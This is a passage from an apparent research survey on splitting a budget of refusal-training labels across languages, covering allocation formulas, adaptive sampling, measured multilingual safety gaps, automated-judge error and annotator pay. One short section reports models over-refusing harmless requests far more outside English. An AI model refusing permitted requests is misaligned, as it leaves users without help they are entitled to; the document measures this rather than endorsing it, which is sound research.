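The formula also shows that population shares are a poor guide to dividing labels, even for a developer who only wants the lowest speaker-weighted average. If languages with 80%, 15% and 5% of the speakers are equally hard and $p = 1/2$, their best shares of the labels are about 67%, 22% and 11%. The smallest language gets about twice its share of speakers because the first labels in a language help the most.

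Price differences are another reason not to copy the population's proportions. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, give the example of a researcher with \$1,000 who wants to know the average body-mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A rural clinic charges \$2 per measurement, and its patients are active in the same proportion as the state's adults. An urban clinic charges \$1, but 80% of its patients are active. The best plan is to buy 424 rural and 152 urban measurements, average within the active and inactive groups, and then weight the two averages by the state's proportions.

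They compare plans by effective sample size, which is the number of measurements divided by $\sum_z q_z^2/p_z$, where $q_z$ is group $z$'s share of the population and $p_z$ its share of the data. Spending the whole budget at the rural clinic matches the population exactly and gives an effective sample size of 500, within 6% of the roughly 529 under the best plan. Data on one group carry no information about the other in this example, so it illustrates the effect of prices but not of transfer.

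How transfer affects the best division depends on the formula used to model transfer. In the model of Rolf and colleagues, other groups' data help only through the total $n$. If all labels cost the same, $n$ is the same for every division, so transfer does not affect which one is best. With effective labels, transfer shifts the best division towards the harder language. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that, for two groups that differ in how the outcome depends on the inputs, the best division gets closer to equal the more the groups differ. All three are reasonable ways to model transfer, so knowing that transfer exists is not enough to tell which language should get more labels.

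Real learning curves also seem to be flatter than the square-root formula predicts. Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five datasets, with a separate exponent for each group. The exponents on the group's own data ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, and only one dataset had values near one half. If refusal training has similar exponents, optimizing the worst-case objective could put nearly all labels in the hardest language unless transfer is strong.

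### What a definite answer requires

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. The two-language formula meets all three conditions for most values of $t$, but a learned model is not guaranteed to meet them.

The easiest condition to meet is that a best allocation exists. A developer can't buy half a label, so the budget allows a finite number of allocations, and one of them must have the lowest average or the lowest maximum harm rate across languages. Finding it can be hard, because there are 1,001 ways to divide 1,000 labels between two languages but about $3 \times 10^{21}$ ways to divide them among ten. A strict cap on harm can also rule out every allocation. The argument assumes that each allocation has a definite harm rate in each language, which may be false.

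The formula gives a single best division, apart from rounding, for every $t$ between 0 and 1, but not at $t = 1$. This uniqueness depends on smooth curves on which each further label helps less than the one before, and a neural network is not guaranteed to have such curves.

The best allocation can be unstable even when the formula is exactly right. Suppose the English and Yoruba prices are the same as before, $a$ is 1 for English and 2 for Yoruba, and the developer uses the worst-case objective. The best plan is to buy only English labels if the developer estimates $t$ at 0.34, and only Yoruba labels if the estimate is 0.32. A change of 0.02 in the estimate moves the entire budget, but the harm rate in Yoruba, which is the one this objective counts, is between 3.1% and 3.3% in every case. The harm rate in English rises from 0.9% with English labels to about 2.8% with Yoruba labels, but the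 objective ignores this.

Harding and colleagues report a similar result for their own problem. If the researcher knows each group's share to within a small relative error $\varepsilon$, the resulting plan is at most about $1 + 6\varepsilon$ times as bad as the best one.

### Ties

Under full transfer, many allocations are optimal. Rolf and colleagues prove the equivalent for their model, where any allocation minimises the error if no group has a term of its own ($\sigma_g = 0$ for all $g$). Ties can also be partial. For example, if labels in Spanish and Portuguese are equally useful to every language, including each other, the theory determines how many labels to buy in the two together, but not how to divide them.

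Trained classifiers sometimes come close to a tie, where different divisions of the data work almost equally well. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of a fine-tuning set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Their tasks included reading chest X-rays, detecting skin lesions and recognising toxic comments. The fitted slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning set contained any.

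They attribute the difference to how far apart the two groups are in the model's internal representations. If the model represents the groups almost identically, data from one group also helps with the other. They tested only two-category classifiers and left the balance of languages in large language models to future work.

Price can break a tie. If $t = 1$ and labels are cheaper in one language, buying them in that language gives more labels and lower harm in every language. If prices are also equal, the developer needs another criterion, such as which language has the most local harms that the test prompts do not cover.

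### Differences too small to measure

Near-ties are harder to deal with because a best allocation exists but the developer can't identify it. Suppose $t = 0.9$ in the two-language formula, and the developer wants to confirm that labels in language 2 are better by comparing harm rates of 6.3% and 6.7%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the developer must test each version of the model on roughly 40,000 independent prompts, just to decide where to put 1,000 training labels. Repeated training runs on the same labels also differ by chance, by an amount that may well exceed a third of a percentage point.

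Even without transfer, averages change little near their minimum. At $t = 0$, any number from about 475 to 740 labels in language 2 gives an unweighted average within 0.2 points of the best. But over that range, the harm rate in language 2 falls from 9.2% to 7.4%, and the rate in language 1 rises from 4.4% to 6.2%. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, average error also changed little across the middle range of allocations, while the error for each group could change considerably.

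The usual remedy is for the developer to set a tolerance, which is the amount of extra harm considered too small to matter. The developer treats every allocation within that margin (the near-optimal region) as acceptable and chooses among them on other grounds. In the example, a developer with a tolerance of 0.2 points could choose 740 labels for language 2, protecting its speakers while barely worsening the average. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) applies a tolerance to a related problem, dividing a budget of test labels between two groups to measure a change in error. Its software checks candidate divisions against the tolerance and reports each as sufficient, insufficient or unresolved. An "unresolved" verdict would also be useful in refusal training, where a developer may otherwise call an allocation the best because of a chance difference.

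A small pilot study does not reliably show how to divide the budget. Rolf and colleagues fitted their curves to a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used the fit to choose how to divide a larger sample under the worst-case objective. They repeated this with ten pilot samples. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new sample of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for a sample of 40,000. Part of this spread is probably because the fitted exponents in this dataset were below 0.1, where the worst-case division is extremely sensitive. Even so, the recommended divisions gave a lower average worst-group error than equal or population shares did. Alloula and colleagues also found such curve fits unstable, and they warn against precise recommendations such as a 35/65 split.

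### Transfer that changes with the model and the training

The derivation treats $t$ as a constant, but $t$ may depend on the model, since Rolf and colleagues found that the best division of the same dataset could shift when they changed the classifier. It may also depend on the labels already bought. Perhaps the model learns to refuse in general from the first few hundred English labels, and learns mainly distinctions specific to English from later ones. If $t$ starts at 0.9 and falls as English labels accumulate, the price rule still works, but the developer has to apply it to the next label rather than the average one. In the English and Yoruba example, the developer would buy English labels until $t$ drops to one third, then switch to Yoruba.

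The order of training is a more serious difficulty. Fine-tuning on English first and Yoruba second may produce a different model from fine-tuning on a random mixture, because later training can partly overwrite what the model learned earlier. Two developers could then buy identical labels and get different harm rates. In that case $r_l(n)$ isn't a function of the allocation, so the allocation that minimises it is undefined.

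To restore a single answer, the developer has to hold fixed the base model, the training method, the order of the data and the other material in the mixture. The harm rate, averaged over repeated runs, then becomes $r_l(n; M, S)$, where $M$ is the model and $S$ the training recipe. There can then be a best allocation, but it is specific to that model and recipe. A company that replaces its base model every few months may have to estimate it again each time, which weakens the case for spending much on a precise answer.

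### When more labels make things worse

Training in some languages can raise the harm rate in another, as it did in Javanese in the Qwen experiment. This makes $t$ negative in the formula. With $t = -0.1$ in both directions, the worst-case objective still has a single solution, at about 255 and 745 labels, but the harm rate in both languages is 7.5% instead of 7.1%. Strong interference can push the effective number of labels below zero, where the formula has no meaning.

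Rolf and colleagues found that a model for detecting malignant skin lesions improved when they removed over 40% of its training data. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. When they left that study out and tested on images from the other studies, the probability that the model ranked a random malignant image above a random benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905. They suggest that the different proportions of malignant images across studies may be part of the reason. Refusal training could plausibly have a similar problem if all the labels in one language were refusals, since the model might then learn to refuse too readily in other languages.

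A best allocation can still exist under negative transfer, but it may leave part of the budget unspent, because additional labels can do harm. To find out whether spending less is better, the developer has to compare smaller purchases of labels with larger ones and test held-out languages as well as the languages it buys labels in.

### Buying labels in rounds

Instead of estimating every curve in advance, a developer can buy some labels, measure the harm rates and then decide where to buy next. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, analysed such a procedure for the worst-case objective. With languages in place of their groups, it works as follows:

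1. Buy two examples in each language. Put one into a common training set and the other into a separate test set for that language.
2. Train the model on the common training set.
3. If some language has fewer than a minimum number of examples, choose the one with the fewest. The minimum rises slowly from round to round.
4. Otherwise, estimate the error in each language and add an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger where there are fewer examples. Choose the language with the highest total.
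5. Buy two more examples in the chosen language, and again put one into each set.
6. Retrain the model and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.

Steps 3 and 4 prevent the procedure from neglecting a language because an early measurement happened to understate its error. In simulations with two groups, Shekhar and colleagues found that a greedy version, which always sampled from the group with the highest measured error, often settled on the wrong division. The versions that continued to explore converged on the right one.

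The benefit of adaptive buying varied in their other experiments. On photographs of faces from five ethnic groups, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up only 14% of the data, and adaptive buying clearly beat equal or natural proportions. On census data, every method eventually reached about 80.5% accuracy in its worst group, and adaptive buying's only advantage was getting there sooner.

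Their proof that a single division equalises the error in all groups assumes that more weight on a group always lowers its error, and that a model trained for one group alone does better on that group than on any other. In the two-language formula, transfer can break both assumptions. At $t = 1$, moving labels to language 2 no longer lowers its harm rate. At $t = 0.5$, a model trained only in language 2 has a harm rate of 6.3% in that language and 4.5% in language 1, so no division equalises the two. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) object that the second assumption often fails in practice.

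An adaptive procedure can give almost all the labels to a group that no longer improves. Alloula and colleagues found that groups with poor initial accuracy did not reliably gain from a larger share of the data, so a high harm rate in a language is, by itself, weak evidence that more labels in that language will help.

Shekhar and colleagues therefore added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a simulation where one group soon reached its maximum accuracy, this raised the other group's accuracy by four points and left the lowest group accuracy about the same. Abernethy and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard. With probability $p$, the procedure takes the next example from the whole population, and otherwise from the worst-off group. Raising $p$ moves the result from the worst-case objective towards the average.

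The procedure of Abernethy and colleagues also takes less computation, because it doesn't retrain the model from the beginning. It repeatedly finds the group with the highest error, draws one example from it and adjusts the model slightly. They prove that after $T$ steps the highest error exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus an allowance for the limited size of the test sets. The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one where training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. The loss of a large language model is not convex, although the method also helped the worst group when they tried it on a small neural network.

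Both procedures need test data in every language, and measuring a harm rate near 7% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 650 test prompts per language. The developer can reuse the prompts, but the retrained model gives new replies, which a person or an automated grader has to judge in every round. Buying labels in larger batches reduces the number of rounds. Even when the procedure is fixed, the final allocation can vary, because chance differences in early rounds can lead to different purchases later. That may be good enough for a developer who mainly wants to avoid large mistakes.

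### Reweighting the labels already bought

A developer can also pursue the worst-case objective without buying anything. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the model to minimise the highest average loss of any group in the existing data:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have high losses. The numbers $n_g$ stay fixed, whereas in the allocation problem the developer chooses them.

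Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this often achieves little in large networks. Such a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss is near zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to emphasise. The errors appear only on new examples. Group DRO worked much better when they stopped training early, before the network had fitted everything. They tested it on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, on the hair colour of celebrities, and on whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy on new examples in the worst group:

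| Task | Ordinary training, run to the end | Group DRO, run to the end | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to three points compared with ordinary training.

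These gains are large for a method that needs no new data, so a developer with very few labels in some language has good reason to try it. Rolf and colleagues compared reweighting with changing the allocation. Reweighting helped most when a group had very few examples, but it helped less than a well-chosen allocation did. Most of its advantage disappeared once the allocation was good. On the book reviews, a simpler form of reweighting by population share increased the error.

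## Measured safety gaps between languages in released models

Every method of dividing labels depends on the harm rate in each language, which researchers have measured in many released models. Each measurement gives one value of $r_l(n)$, at the allocation the developer chose. It can show where the need is greatest, but not how far the rate would fall if the developer bought another thousand labels, which depends partly on why the rate is high.

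In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 harmful requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and to none of 75 in English. The test cannot show how much of this gap comes from faulty translation, errors by the program that graded the answers, limited pre-training in those languages or cultural framing. More safety labels would solve only some of these problems.

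### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate some of these causes with item response theory, a method for scoring exams. They treated the models as candidates, the harmful prompts as questions, and safe responses as correct answers. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine languages. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten replies to every prompt from each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

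The probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(A_{jL} - D_{iL})\big), \qquad A_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad D_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

where $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $A_{jL}$ is the configuration's ability to respond safely in the language, and $D_{iL}$ is the difficulty of the prompt in that language. The other terms are:

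- $\theta_j$, the general safety of the configuration;
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much safer or less safe that configuration is in language $L$;
- $\beta_i$, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- $\gamma_L$, the extra difficulty of language $L$ for all configurations;
- $\tau_{iL}$, the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language;
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

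English is the baseline, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero for English. As an invented example, suppose $\alpha = 2$, $\theta = 1$ and $\beta = -0.5$. The chance of a harmful answer in English is then 5%. If Swahili has $\delta = -0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the chance rises to 12%. If the Swahili version of the prompt also has $\tau = 0.5$, the chance rises to 27%.

The best use of the label budget may depend on which term accounts for the unsafe responses. A low $\theta$ means the model is weak in every language, so the developer might look for the cheapest labels that transfer. A strongly negative $\delta$ is a better reason to buy labels in that language, because the model does worse there than its general safety and the language's shared difficulty would predict. A large $\tau$ concerns single prompts, and the first step is to check the translation. The question about hot-wiring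 a car had some of the largest values of $\tau$, and its Bengali version asks how to warm a car up.

However, mistranslation explains little of the overall pattern. Native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they rated, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. After accounting for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

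In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest harm rate of all ten languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali prompts is unlikely to explain this gap, because Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of the replies they checked, and leaving those out changed the harm rates by less than one percentage point. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

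The figure of 22 makes the pattern look broader than it is, since different settings of one model behave alike. With one setting per model, English was worst for 6 of 16 models. The pattern also changes with the test set. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on MultiJail. Some change is expected because the two sets share only four languages. Still, a developer who sent labels to the worst language might have chosen a different one depending on the test set.

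Separating the causes requires assumptions, because the same data would fit equally well if $\gamma_L$ were higher and every $\tau_{iL}$ in that language correspondingly lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. When they replaced English with another baseline language, the ranking of models stayed similar, but two lists of the 100 prompts with the highest $\tau$ typically had only about 55 in common. A developer can therefore rely more on the estimates for whole models than on a list of problem prompts.

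The fitted formula also predicted responses in a language that the researchers had left out. Given one safe and one unsafe response in that language, it gave the safe one the higher probability 87.5% of the time. Prompts that are dangerous in one language therefore tend to be dangerous in others. Tests in ten languages give some information about an eleventh, but they cannot reveal a prompt that is dangerous only in that language.

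### Weaker protection and less help at once

A high harm rate is only half of what a language can suffer. Yoon and colleagues compare the safety cost in each language, the share of comparisons in which the copy without refusals gives the more helpful reply, with the cost in English. The difference is the marginal safety cost:

$$\text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

The study translated 100 prompts from each of its three test sets into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini compared each pair of replies twice, once in each order. The study measured harm rates separately on MultiJail.

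| Model | Safety cost in English | Mean marginal cost in the other five languages | Harm rate in English | Harm rates in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | +19.3 points | 5.4% | 3.5–8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | +10.9 points | 6.7% | 3.2–9.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | +0.6 points | 7.9% | 8.9–16.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | −10.3 points | 6.7% | 3.5–10.2% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that users of other languages are consistently worse off than English speakers. The averages clearly support this for two of the four models.

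On this measure of lost helpfulness, 50% means that neither version is more helpful. Gemma scores 17.5% in English and about 37% in other languages, so the original model still gives the better reply most of the time in every language, but its lead over the copy without refusals is smaller outside English. Safety training may reduce helpfulness more in those languages, or removing the refusals may have done more damage in English. To check, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary questions that don't sound dangerous. The gap between English and the other languages disappeared for Qwen2.5 and fell to 6.2 points for Gemma, so perhaps a third of Gemma's gap is unrelated to refusal.

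A language has what the paper calls a double penalty if safety training lowers its harm rate by less than in English and its safety cost is higher. The paper places most non-English results in this group, but in its tables only about half of the 20 combinations of model and language meet both conditions. Llama-3.3 in Arabic is a fairly clear case, with a harm rate of 15.2% against 7.9% in English and a marginal cost of 4.6 points. Gemma in Arabic has a large marginal cost of 19.3 points, but its harm rate is 8.3% against 5.4% in English, a difference that chance could easily produce with 315 prompts.

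A model can refuse too little and too much in the same language. For example, a model might give each request a danger score and refuse when the score is above zero. In English, harmful requests might average 2 and similar harmless ones −2, with scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 1 for each kind. The model would then make the wrong choice on 2.3% of each kind. In a language it understands less well, the averages might be 1 and −1, and both error rates would rise to 16%. More examples of refusals would mainly make the model refuse more of everything. To reduce both errors, the developer needs labels that teach the model the difference, such as harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones.

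The two errors can also vary separately across languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that one model refused harmful prompts about equally often in 12 languages, but its over-refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11. A second model refused too few harmful requests outside English. A single score that pools harmful and harmless prompts would hide this difference, and a developer who relied on it could buy refusal examples for a model that already refuses too much.

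### When the judge is wrong

Nearly all of these figures come from automated judges. A joint exercise by government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, tested how closely such judges agree with people (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages and ran them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open models from 2024. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged each reply, and human annotators then reviewed the judgments.

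Human evaluators generally judged safeguards to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with scores within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The automated judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in Farsi, French and Korean. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the gap being measured. In the most common type of disagreement, the model began with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the reply because of the warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice, and the judge accepted the reply although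 the annotator did not.

The human judgments are also imperfect. Most languages had few annotators, some of whom judged a prompt differently when they saw it again. The reported results come from a single run in each language.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers wrote 500 prompts about matters such as caste, religion and health rumours, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. They tested ten models and used GPT-4o to sort the replies into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. On a sample of 3,000 replies, GPT-4o's kappa with human annotators was about 0.64,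 close to the 0.67 between the annotators, so much of the error seems to come from replies that people also find hard to classify.

Even moderate judge error can make a model look inconsistent across languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. If a model behaved identically in every language and the judge labelled each reply correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, all 12 labels would match for only about 12% of prompts. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge may repeat the same mistake in several languages, so some of the inconsistency may well be genuine, but the 12.8% figure cannot show how much.

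Judge error matters most for allocation when it differs between languages. If the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the observed harm rate is

$$q = r(1 - m) + (1 - r)f$$

Two languages with the same true harm rate of 5% can have different observed rates. If the judge misses 20% of harmful replies in the first language and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the observed rate is 8.8%. If it misses 50% and wrongly flags 1% in the second, the observed rate is 3.5%. The second language looks safer only because the judge's error rates differ. A developer who knows the miss rate $m$ and the false-flag rate $f$ can solve for the true harm rate $r$, but estimating $m$ and $f$ requires human judgments in that language.

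When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same replies, chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 in Korean, 0.78 in English and 0.66 in Javanese. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge raised the measured harm rate of GPT-4o-mini from 6.6% to 9.7%. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) finds that only 33 of 650 papers from computational linguistics venues that mention LLM judges use them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those 33 use a single judge model.

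### The worst language may be worst by chance

Even with a perfect judge, a developer who looks for the worst of many languages will find one. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, have test prompts in 60 languages and published results for eight open models language by language. Suppose a model has a true harm rate of exactly 5% in all 60 languages, and the developer tests each on 200 independent prompts. The standard error in one language is

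$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

On average, the highest of the 60 observed rates will then be close to 9% and the lowest close to 2%. A developer who follows the worst-case objective would assign labels to the language with the 9% rate, although no language needs them more than another.

A new test can then seem to confirm the mistake. Suppose the developer buys labels in that language, retrains the model and tests it on 200 new prompts. Even if the labels had no effect, the expected harm rate is 5%, so the rate would seem to have fallen by almost half.

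Larger tests reduce the problem. With 1,000 prompts per language, the highest observed rate would average about 6.7%, but the developer would need to judge 60,000 replies for each version of the model. If the test uses translations of the same prompts in every language, the spread will probably be smaller than in this calculation, because hard prompts tend to be hard in every language.

A developer can also compare the spread of the observed rates with the spread expected from chance alone. In the example, chance gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the observed rates also vary by about 1.5 points, there is no evidence that the languages differ. If they vary by 3 points, chance accounts for about a quarter of the variance ($1.54^2 / 3^2 \approx 0.26$), and the usual correction moves each language about a quarter of the way back towards the average. A language with an observed rate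 of 12% would then get an estimate of about 10% and still be a strong candidate for labels. The language at 9% would not be a strong candidate if all the differences were due to chance.

### Paying for tests from the same budget

A developer therefore has to spend part of the budget on evaluation labels, which are human judgments used to measure the model instead of training it. Training and evaluation need separate prompts, since a model may handle a prompt well only because it saw that prompt in training.

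The number of evaluation labels needed depends mainly on the number of languages. Suppose the budget buys 12,000 labels, all at the same price. Collecting 200 human judgments per language would use about 3% of the budget for two languages but all of it for 60, which would leave no labels for training.

An automated judge can label most replies if people check a sample of its decisions, but the sample has to be fairly large. If annotators check $k$ replies that the judge accepted and find no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of harmful replies among all those accepted is about $3/k$. With 50 checks the limit is 6%, which is higher than many of the harm rates that the developer is trying to measure. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 checks per language, or 18,000 for 60 languages.

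It makes sense to use human judgments where they could change how labels are divided among languages. The developer might run the automated judge in every language and have people check its decisions in the few languages with the highest estimated harm rates and in those where the judge is least reliable. A language that looks safe may belong in the second group, since the judge may be missing harmful responses. If a language still appears to have a high harm rate on new prompts, it is a reasonable candidate for labels.

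To learn whether those labels work, the developer has to compare the model with a version that had the same training without them. Suppose the labels lower the harm rate from 10% to 7%. If the two versions are tested on independent sets of prompts, the developer needs about 690 judged replies from each for this difference to be twice its standard error. If people judge all the replies, that takes 1,380 labels for one language, more than a tenth of the budget in the example. Using the same prompts for both versions or testing related languages as a group would reduce the number, but a group average can hide a failure in one language.

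## What safety labels cost in different languages, and how developers divide them now

How many labels a budget buys depends on the price $c_l$, but large developers rarely disclose what they pay vendors. Most known figures come from academic dataset papers, which report what researchers paid for a few thousand judgments, often to build a test set. A company that orders 100,000 labels may pay quite different rates.

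### What annotators earn

*SEA-Guard* (2026) and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) are safety datasets for the same seven languages of South-East Asia, among them Thai, Burmese and Tamil. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter for 17 languages, and its makers paid people to check translated data in 16 of them. Together with *TukaBench*, they give these rates:

| Dataset | Work | Languages | Pay |
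|---|---|---|---|
| *TukaBench* | Correcting machine-translated prompts | 7 African | $0.50 per prompt |
| *SEA-Guard* | Reviewing safety samples | 7 South-East Asian | $18 an hour |
| *SEA-SafeguardBench* | Labelling and translating | 7 South-East Asian | $18 an hour |
| *PolyGuard* | Checking translations and safety labels | 16 | $12 an hour |

Each project paid one rate for all its languages, but at an hourly rate, labels cost more in languages where they take longer to produce. At $18 an hour, correcting a prompt costs $0.60 if it takes two minutes and $1.50 if it takes five, and it probably takes longer where machine translation is poor. If annotators are paid a fixed amount per prompt, slower work lowers their hourly earnings instead. At the *TukaBench* rate, an annotator earns $15 an hour at two minutes per prompt and $6 at five. If labels cost the same in every language, a developer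 who wanted to protect Yoruba speakers would never gain by buying English labels instead, unless the labels transferred fully. There seems to be no published comparison of what the same safety label costs in, for example, English, Hindi and Yoruba.

Some projects report no price for their labels. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test for models that process both images and text, used its own co-authors as labellers and hired nobody. *AfriGuard* gives no figure but states that pay followed international wage standards and exceeded the average daily wage in each country.

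Most of this work also requires good English. *PolyGuard* accepted only people fluent in English and the target language, and the annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* were students at a university with an English entry test. This narrows the supply of annotators, which may raise the price. It also excludes people who speak only the local language, who depend most on a model's safety in that language.

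The number of annotators hired for a language is a poor guide to how scarce they are. Thai had the most annotators of any language in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, with 15 of 50, but only two of 32 in *SEA-Guard*. These numbers probably reflect whom the researchers could reach.

### Fixed costs and small purchases

A team has to find and test annotators, write guidelines and train people to follow them before it gets any usable labels. *SEA-SafeguardBench* gave each candidate ten trial samples, checked the answers by hand and paid even those who failed. In addition to 30 annotators, *AfriGuard* needed ten language coordinators, three senior annotators and two administrators, who together made up a third of the team.

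If $F_l$ is the cost of setting up a team in language $l$, the budget constraint becomes

$$\sum_{l:\, n_l > 0} F_l + \sum_l c_l\, n_l \le B$$

The setup cost changes the comparison between English and Yoruba even when each label costs the same. In an invented example, a label costs $1 in both languages, the developer already has an English team, and a Yoruba team costs $1,500 to set up. A budget of $2,000 buys 2,000 English labels or 500 Yoruba ones, so English labels protect Yoruba speakers better if the transfer coefficient is above 0.25. A budget of $20,000 buys 20,000 English labels or 18,500 Yoruba ones, so English labels are better only if the coefficient is above 0.925. The better choice can therefore depend on the size of the developer's budget.

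Fixed costs are another reason not to spread a small budget over many languages. If set-up costs the same in every language, setting up teams in ten new languages would use three quarters of a $20,000 budget and leave enough for 500 labels per language. The first labels in a language may help the most, but the developer has to pay the set-up cost to get them.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test that uses exam questions and does not concern safety, comes closest to publishing a minimum purchase. Its lowest pay band starts at 300 questions, at $0.50 each, and the rate rises to $0.70 for contributions of 1,201 to 2,000. Each thousand after that earns $50, or $0.05 a question. The organisers presumably had little use for a few dozen questions, or for an unlimited number from one contributor.

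A developer may have to pay the set-up cost more than once, because teams break up. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Aya, a volunteer project run by the AI company Cohere to collect training data in many languages. The Burmese group began with 35 volunteers and stopped contributing when civil war broke out. The Armenian coordinator also left because of a conflict, and power cuts interrupted meetings elsewhere.

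### Exposure to disturbing material

Safety annotators read requests for help with violence, abuse and self-harm, and each has to read more of them where few people are qualified. *PolyGuard* spread 2,400 judgments over 191 people, or about 13 each. In *AfriGuard*, three people per language labelled about 2,000 prompts each. Half of the prompts were unsafe, so each annotator read roughly a thousand harmful requests.

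*AfriGuard* offered annotators safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. It also used a model to write the prompts, partly to reduce people's contact with the material. *SEA-Guard* let annotators opt out. These measures raise the price of a label, probably most in languages with few annotators, because a developer who limits each person's exposure has to recruit more people. *AfriGuard* does not report what its measures cost or how the annotators fared.

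### AfriGuard as a worked case

*AfriGuard* covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers built it in these steps:

1. The language model Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios for each language in English, set in countries where people speak it.
2. Three native speakers rated whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic.
3. Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, with a response to each.
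4. Three native speakers marked each prompt as safe or unsafe and assigned it to one of ten categories of harm.
5. Google's translation service translated everything, and annotators corrected the result.

Step 4 alone therefore took six judgments per prompt, or about 12,000 per language. At *PolyGuard*'s hourly rate, and assuming each judgment takes a minute, these would cost around $2,400 per language, excluding translation checks and coordination.

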